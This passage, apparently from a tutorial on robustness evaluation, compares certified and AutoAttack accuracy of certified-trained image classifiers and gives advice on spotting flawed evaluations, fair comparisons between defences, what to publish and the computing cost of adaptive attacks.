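Certified training produces networks that are easy to verify. Melis and colleagues use interval bounds in training and also have the network imitate a teacher network, which was trained on attacked images in the ordinary way. The table compares the resulting networks' certified accuracy with their accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ limit | Certified | Under AutoAttack | Undecided |
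|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.53% | 98.55% | 0.02 points |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.98% | 94.64% | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.08% | 68.39% | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.84% | 36.69% | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.19% | 31.14% | 2.95 |

AutoAttack is not adaptive, but that hardly matters for these networks, because no attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 could lower their accuracy by more than another 0.85 points.

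At the same limit, the teacher had 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Melis and colleagues therefore put its certified accuracy at about 0%. Ten images are too few to be sure, because a network with 25% certified accuracy would have none of ten random images certified about 6% of the time. The teacher's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from close to zero to 42%. If it is above 36.69%, the teacher is more robust than the new network, but nobody knows whether it is.

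The proof also comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images, 53.69% for the certified network compared with 73.55% for the teacher. When Melis and colleagues reduced the weight that training gives to the interval bounds on TinyImageNet, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply. Training choices that make a network hard to verify can therefore widen the undecided part, even when the attack and the verifier stay the same.

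### Warning signs

Accuracy under attack should never be lower than certified accuracy. If it is, the two figures may refer to different inputs, attack sizes or measures of distance, or abstentions may be counted in only one of them. If none of these explains the gap, the certificate or its code is wrong. The tester should compare the results image by image, because totals can hide the problem. In the worked example, 530 survivors and 480 certificates would look consistent even if the attack had broken 20 of the certified images.

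An adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one is also a bad sign, because an attacker who knows the defence could always run the standard attack instead. This happened with smoothed classifiers when the attack used a single noise draw, and with the jailbreak defence that Lin and colleagues tested. Pooling the results hides the adaptive attack's weakness, so the tester should also publish the result of each attack.

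Comparisons between defences need the same attacker and equal effort put into each defence. In CARVY-FL's backdoor test, the malicious clients reached more groups under one defence than under the other. Saxena and colleagues report that their training method raises PatchCleanser's certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0%, but the 4.8% comes from a normally trained network. They note that PatchCleanser's designers had trained theirs on partly hidden images.

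Melis and colleagues compare their method with CC-DIST, which also learns from a teacher. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, their own version of CC-DIST had a certified accuracy of 59.80%, 5.40 points below their method. They acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap, and CC-DIST's published figure is 64.60%, about half a point below their best result. Their version of CC-DIST also did better under AutoAttack, at 69.97% compared with 68.38%. Its residual robustness is between 59.80% and 69.97%, and their method's is between 65.20% and 68.38%, so either network could be more robust.

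Kaulen and colleagues tuned several certified training methods with the same search procedure. They found better settings than the published ones for most of the methods, and much smaller advances in recent years than earlier papers had claimed. They recommend comparing methods over the whole range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy, because a comparison at a single setting can favour one method over another.

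### What to publish

Others should be able to repeat the test and improve the attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that robustness results are particularly sensitive to the attack's settings and implementation, so naming the attack is not enough. The tester should publish:

- the code for the defence, the attacks and the certification, with the trained model if possible
- the random seeds and the list of test inputs, once testing is over
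- the attack budget, including the size limit, steps, restarts, noise draws and queries
- what the attacker knew, including any grouping, noise distribution, seed or certificates
- the result for every input under every attack, and the finished adversarial inputs

Sun and colleagues publish their seed, most of their settings and separate results for each hash, so readers can work out the 0.2993 ceiling and remove C-PDQ from the averages. A more exact description of the attack's objective would show whether it targeted the majority vote.

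Cullen and colleagues, in *Position*, also want researchers to report hardware needs, running time and how much of the work can run in parallel. They cite a yearly competition for neural network verifiers as a model because it gives all entrants the same computing environment, though the competition does not cover randomised smoothing.

### The cost, and what attacks cannot prove

Adaptive testing can require a lot of computation. With 1,000 steps, ten restarts and 128 noise draws, an attack on a randomised defence needs 1.28 million gradient computations per input, or 1.28 billion for 1,000 inputs. Designing the attack also takes skilled work, and the people who know the defence best are often those who most want it to succeed. Carlini and colleagues urge designers to try as hard as they can to break their own defence.

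Running the tests in a suitable order can save much of the computing. In the worked example, the tester could run AutoAttack and the verifier first, which would leave only 110 images neither broken nor certified. Running the adaptive attacks on just those images cuts the computing they need by 89% and gives the same final range. The tester should still attack a sample of the certified images to check for faults in the certificate, and would need to run the adaptive attacks on all the images to report the accuracy under each attack separately.

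No finite set of attacks can prove a defence robust. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works, and failed attacks can only make that more plausible. De Palma and colleagues report a common view that surviving a strong set of attacks is enough for many practical uses, though doubts remain where safety is critical.

For the inputs it covers, a certificate rules out successful attacks within the threat model, including future ones. In the worked example, a better attack within the threat model could lower accuracy from 53% to 48%, but no further. The certificates for the perceptual hashes set no such limit at an attack size of 40, so a better attack could in principle defeat every match.
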